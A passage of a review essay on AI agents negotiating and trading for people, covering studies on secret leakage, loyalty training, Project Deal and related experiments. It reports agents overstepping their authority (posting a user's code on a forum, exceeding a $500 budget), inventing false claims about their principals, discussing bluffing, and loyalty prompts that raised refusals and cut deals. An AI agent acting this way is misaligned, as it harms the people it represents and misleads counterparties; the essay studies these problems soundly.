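Li and Shi then tried a prompt with seven rules about loyalty, and trained smaller models to imitate a larger one that had this prompt. With both methods, fewer leaks came with more refusals, a trade-off they argue is a structural limit. Liu found a similar trade-off when testing the prompt on Qwen3.5-9B. It reduced breaches, but the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 59% to 26%, and faithful success fell by 7 percentage points.

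Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, give some reason to doubt that the limit is fixed. They built a set of 10,298 examples covering 42 kinds of situation, and used it to train small models against another language model. This opponent sees only the conversation and tries to work out the principal's private facts from the agent's reply. The agent's reward is

R = U − 0.5L, where L = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

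U is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the reply advances the principal's task without conceding unfavourable terms. L is the leakage. Each private fact has a weight wᵢ, from 1 to 3, for how damaging its disclosure would be, and a score sᵢ, from 0 to 1, for how much of it the opponent recovered.

Suppose the tenant has two secrets, a reservation value with a weight of 3 and an urgent need to move with a weight of 2. A fairly useful reply (U = 0.67) that reveals only the first has a leakage of 3/5 and gets a reward of 0.67 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.37. Refusing to discuss the flat leaks nothing but is also useless, so it gets 0. Proposing a good deal without revealing either secret gets 1. The model therefore can't get a high reward just by withholding information.

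Training reduced the leakage score of the eight-billion-parameter models by 31 to 44 percentage points and raised their usefulness by up to 11 points. A smaller model trained in the same way also beat an earlier eight-billion-parameter model on PrincipalBench. So a model that leaks information can be trained to leak less and be more useful, though these results don't show how much stronger models could improve. GPT-5.5 certainly had room to improve, since it revealed a user's budget and lease constraints in one rental negotiation.

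These gains were for single replies. A landlord who exchanges ten messages with the agent might piece together a limit that no single message reveals. The opponent also didn't learn during training, so a cleverer one might find clues that it missed.

Huang and colleagues also trained the models to resist manipulation, which can harm the principal even if the agent keeps every secret. They gave the models false endorsements and other misleading material, and rewarded decisions that the reliable evidence supported. This raised the share of correct decisions by up to 29 percentage points.

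### Staying within the agent's authority

Agents can also expose information by doing things nobody asked them to do. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose principal wanted help with a programming error and let it consult an online forum. The agent found the right answer but also posted the principal's sensitive code on the forum.

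Their benchmark has 286 such tasks, based on 44 real cases in which an agent overstepped. Four models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning and in each of three programs that run models as agents. They went beyond their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The lowest rate for any combination of model, reasoning level and program was 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the highest was 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. These rates probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers chose situations where agents had already gone wrong.

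Agents overstepped at almost the same rate overall at the low reasoning setting (19.3%) as at the high one (19.1%). They overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when something in their environment maliciously pushed them to (17.6%), which suggests that training against attacks isn't enough. They overstepped less often when they consulted the principal before finishing (14.0%) than when they didn't (21.6%), though this may be partly because agents that ask are more careful in other ways.

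Clearer instructions might help. Colliander, citing a report in the *Financial Times*, writes that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how agents should negotiate for people. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, the company wants to understand how lawyers push for their clients while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea is for the user to sign a document, much like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic has also considered how often an agent should check in with its principal, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". The company declined to comment to the newspaper.

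A signed mandate could specify which terms the tenant's agent may accept alone and what it may reveal. It might allow the agent to mention that rent matters more than the lease, but not that the flat across town is only tolerable. The mandate wouldn't guarantee that the agent complied, and most of the models Liu tested broke rules in their instructions. Colliander reports that Anthropic's researchers have also suggested certifying agents, as regulators certify human brokers, and testing whether an agent has understood its client.

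### What may an agent refuse to say?

An agent can protect its principal's limit by staying silent or by lying, and loyalty alone doesn't rule out lying. Liu's measure of faithful success doesn't penalize false claims to the counterparty, so an agent could score well by inventing a rival offer.

Human negotiators have some freedom to bluff. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* forbid lawyers to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to the other side. But the official comment on that rule adds that, by convention, statements about what a client would settle for don't ordinarily count as statements of material fact.

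Suppose the landlord asks for the most the tenant would pay on a 24-month lease from the 1st. The true answer is 1,100.

| The agent's reply | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "I can't discuss limits, but we can offer 1,000." | Honest, and keeps the limit secret |
| "Rent matters more to my client than the length of the lease." | Honest, and may help both sides find a better deal |
| "My client can't go above 1,000." | False, though lawyers' conventions would probably allow it |
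| "Another landlord has offered us 1,000." | A false claim about the facts, which the rule would normally forbid |

There is a good case for holding AI agents to a stricter standard than lawyers and ruling out the third reply too. The first reply protects the tenant almost as well. And if agents routinely lie about tenants' limits, landlords have less reason to believe them about tenants' priorities, which makes trades like the low-rent deal harder to find. A strictly honest agent may do somewhat worse against a landlord who would have believed the bluff, and a tenant should know that before choosing such an agent.

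Huang and colleagues also let the agent withhold only information that the other side could exploit, and they put legal and safety obligations ahead of loyalty. If the law requires a tenant to disclose something, the tenant's agent can't withhold it.

The agent also has to be consistent about what it declines to answer. Suppose the landlord asks whether the tenant could pay 1,100. If the agent says "no" whenever that is true and declines to answer otherwise, the landlord can infer "yes" when it declines. The agent therefore has to decline every question about the tenant's limit, even when an honest answer would help the tenant.

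## How well have agents represented real people in trades?

When researchers invent the people their agents represent, they can check every deal against the preferences they wrote, but the deals don't affect anyone real. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), by contrast, 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office let AI agents trade their belongings, then met to hand over the goods.

In December 2025, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the instructions for that person's agent, which had $100 to spend. For a week, the agents advertised, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform. They couldn't consult the people they represented, which Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment.

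The agents listed more than 500 items and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, or about $22 a deal. On average, each person took part in about five deals, as a buyer or seller.

### What a stronger model was worth

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time, with the same people and goods, but only one counted. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. The volunteers learned about this comparison only after answering a survey about the results.

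Many items sold in more than one copy, so the company could compare prices for the same item.

| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | Yes |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | Yes |
| Deals per person | 2.1 more | Yes |
| Chance that an item sells | 7 percentage points higher | No |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 higher | No |

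The average price was $20, so each price effect is 12% or 13% of that. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the estimated price effects may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

These figures show which model bargained better, but not whether people ended up with things they liked. A higher price only moves money from one colleague to another, and two extra deals benefit someone only if that person wanted what the agent bought.

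*The Automated but Risky Game*, a study of simulated retail negotiations between buyers' and sellers' agents, found similar inequality, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025). Buyers with the weaker agent paid around 2% more than when the two agents were equally capable, while sellers with the weaker agent lost up to 14% of their profit. These may be similar amounts of money. If a shop makes a $14 profit on a $100 product, selling it for $98 cuts that profit by about 14%.

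Some of those agents also ignored their principals' limits. One had a budget of $500 for an iPhone that normally cost about $1,000, and bought it for $900. A measure of bargaining skill would count that as a 10% discount, but the buyer is $400 over budget and would presumably have preferred not to buy the phone. The models in that study are now old, and no real money was spent.

### Did people's own instructions matter?

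The volunteers in Project Deal wanted different things from their agents. One didn't want to seem like a haggler when trading with coworkers, while another wrote "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which volunteers asked for aggressive bargaining.

Items from those sellers sold for about $6 more, but the same sellers had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once the company accounted for this, the difference in sale price shrank to around $1, which could be due to chance. Buyers who asked for aggression paid 56 cents more than others, which could also be due to chance. Asking for aggression had no significant effect on whether an item sold. The prices people named therefore seem to have mattered more than the negotiating style they asked for.

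This is weak evidence that style makes no difference, because the volunteers chose their own instructions. Someone who asks for a tough agent may also be selling different things, or pricing them too high. Anthropic acknowledges that its result is in some tension with Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), who found that people's prompting strategies and demographics did affect how well their agents performed.

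Anthropic addressed part of this problem in Project Swap, a book market it ran as a more controlled sequel and reported on in September 2026. It re-ran every trading floor dozens of times, changing the models and the agents' instructions. Anthropic reports that the choice of model again affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The company set the instructions itself this time, so differences between the people who chose them can't explain the result. But the finding is only about how agents negotiate, and the most useful thing a person can tell an agent may have nothing to do with negotiating.

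### What a short interview misses

One agent in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that Claude had modeled his preferences so accurately. The agent guessed his taste in snowboards very well, but it apparently didn't know that he had one, and a second snowboard is worth much less than the first.

A test that compared the man's ranking of snowboards with the agent's wouldn't reveal this mistake. The agent made it because it was missing a fact about his circumstances, as the tenant's agent would be if it didn't know that the flat across town had been taken. Sending him a photo and asking "shall I buy this?" would almost certainly have prevented it.

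Agents also made things up about the people they represented. While two agents were arranging for one volunteer to spend a day with another's dog, one explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The humans went ahead with the outing and the false claim did no harm, but if an agent invented a detail about a tenant's job or moving date, a landlord might rely on it.

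Project Swap gives a better idea of how much missing information affects trades. Employees at six offices each brought in a book to give away, and each agent had to find its person a summer read they would enjoy. In the ten-book ranking, the agents had put only 61% of pairs in the right order. Anthropic attributes the market's shortfall mostly to such gaps in the agents' knowledge, not to how they traded.

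Skilled trading can't make up for this, as a simple example shows. Suppose two people might swap books, and each is equally likely to prefer either book. Each person's agent judges independently whether the swap would suit that person, and the swap goes ahead if both agents think it would.

| Result of the swaps that both agents favour | Agents guess | Agents are right 61% of the time | Agents are right 80% of the time |
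|---|---|---|---|
| Both people gain | 25% | 37% | 64% |
| One gains and one loses | 50% | 48% | 32% |
| Both lose | 25% | 15% | 4% |

At 61%, both people gain from little more than a third of the swaps, however well the agents negotiate. A wider choice of books helps somewhat. If people's tastes and the agents' estimates both follow bell curves, the book an agent ranks first out of ten would come about fourth in its person's own ranking on average, while a book picked at random would come between fifth and sixth.

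Agents could learn more about their readers without a longer chat. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave GPT-5 people's past reviews and descriptions of the items it could recommend. With no further training, it did about as well as a conventional recommender system trained on around a million records of what users had chosen or rated. For books on Goodreads, the conventional system needed between 300,000 and a million records to match GPT-5. This suggests a participant's old reviews would have helped an agent in Project Swap, although recommending a book is easier than trading for one.

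Newer agents still have trouble finding out what people want but don't say. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test in which the payments company Visa sent 22 agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each shopper had a list of needs, such as a television that worked with a child's games console and could be returned within 30 days, but volunteered only some of them. The agents bought something suitable about 57% of the time. The best two, from Google and Meta, did so 82% of the time. The five agents that were most expensive to run averaged 67%, compared with 50% for the five cheapest.

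As in CoShop, the shoppers were AI agents, so the exact rates may not apply to people. But Visa knew what each shopper needed, so it could judge whether a television was suitable without asking whether the shopper was happy.

### Adviser, coach or delegate?

The agents in Project Deal had complete control. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared complete control with two arrangements that leave the final decision to the person. In the study, 243 people played a trading game in groups of three, using coloured chips worth different amounts to different players. Players took turns proposing a swap, which the other two could accept or refuse.

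Each person played three games, with a different kind of AI help available in each. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change. A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. A delegate made the move for the player, who couldn't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could take any turn without the help.

The researchers measured each group's total gain as a share of the most it could have gained. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI gained 53.7% of that maximum.

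| Type of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in the group's share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

People clearly preferred the adviser, often because it left them in control, but it is less clear that the delegate served them best. Zhu and colleagues call the delegate's gain significant in their abstract, but it no longer is once they correct for having made three comparisons (p = 0.10). The gain is also suspiciously high, because it implies that groups with a delegate captured about 62% of the possible gains. That is more than the 59.5% captured by simulated groups made up entirely of agents, even though the human players delegated only about half of their offers.

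Zhu and colleagues think people spoiled the AI's good advice. Players changed 29% of the adviser's proposed trades, more often making them smaller than larger, and usually ignored the coach. But this can't fully explain the results, because accepted offers made with the adviser's help created almost as much value as those made by the delegate (3.2 compared with 3.3). The difference was larger for offers people wrote alone, which created 3.1 in games with a delegate and 2.7 in games with an adviser. The researchers suggest that the delegate's offers may have improved everyone else's, but also that better bargainers may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate. Time pressure was also a disadvantage for the adviser, because players had 60 seconds for each turn and spent more than ten of them waiting for the AI.

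The experiment also leaves out the main reason to keep a person involved. The researchers decided what each chip was worth to each player, so the AI couldn't misjudge a player's tastes or overlook their circumstances. In a real trade, a person who overrules the agent may be correcting it. An adviser would have suggested the snowboard, and the man it acted for would have said that he already had one.

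Zhu and colleagues propose a compromise called a veto window, in which the agent announces a trade and goes ahead unless the person objects in time. This seems a good balance for a $20 item. It would be riskier for a lease, where silence shouldn't count as approval because a tenant who missed the message would be bound by the deal.

### Can people tell how well an agent represented them?

Anthropic concluded that volunteers represented by Haiku, the weaker model, got worse deals but didn't notice. It asked volunteers to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being fair. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06.

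Those averages don't show that individual deals were fair, because one deal that is unfair to the buyer and another that is equally unfair to the seller also average 4. If one end of the scale stood for buyers and the other for sellers, Haiku's losses when buying would tend to cancel out its losses when selling.

The volunteers also ranked what they had bought and sold in the four copies of the market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 preferred the Haiku one. This split is consistent with people being unable to tell the difference, but also with a modest preference for Opus. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's result for the difference to be statistically significant. If 60% of people preferred what Opus got them, a test this small would detect it only about 15% of the time.

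Participants also had little to notice, since having Haiku would have cost the average person around $2.50 a deal, or about $14 in total. The markets produced different sets of purchases too, so someone might reasonably prefer the one where they paid a little more but got the better bike.

Even in a large survey, people couldn't easily judge an agent against deals they never saw. Suppose the tenant's agent accepts the middle deal, worth 0.65, when it could have had the low-rent deal, worth 0.8. The tenant compares the new flat with the one across town, worth 0.55, and is pleased. Another agent might correctly refuse a lease worth 0.5 and leave its tenant with the flat across town. That tenant may well be disappointed, although only the first agent made a mistake.

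People also tend to rate systems that claim to know them generously. Nearly everyone who tested CLIPR approved of its summary of their preferences, even though the summary led to the wrong choice about one time in seven. In Project Deal, the agents were also entertaining. One volunteer asked for an agent that talked like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it stayed in character while buying a bike. Most volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. That is good evidence that they enjoyed it, but only 52 of the 69 volunteers finished the survey, and those who enjoyed it most may have been more likely to finish.

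The volunteers were also unusual in that they worked for the company that made the agents, traded with colleagues they would see again, and spent money the company had given them. Anthropic points out that they chose to take part and that it didn't make the market especially competitive. A landlord's agent would have more reason to exploit gaps in what the tenant's agent knows. But a tenant would probably brief an agent more carefully about a year's rent than about a $12 purchase, so it's hard to say whether agents would represent people better or worse when more is at stake.

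Companies with something to sell ran most of these tests. Anthropic found that its more advanced model got better prices, which could help it sell a model it charges more for, though it also published its data and methods. *Choose Your Agent* tested a Google model, and most of its researchers work at Google DeepMind. Visa is building tools for payments by agents. None of these companies hid poor results, such as the duplicate snowboard. But each decided what to count as success, and counting completed deals or happy customers will generally make an agent look better than comparing its choices with what the person would have chosen.

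Researchers could make that comparison by asking people to rank or price everything on offer before they see what their agent got. The ten-book ranking in Project Swap partly does this. With rankings of the actual goods, researchers could check how often an agent passed over something its principal wanted more. They would also have to ask what people already own.
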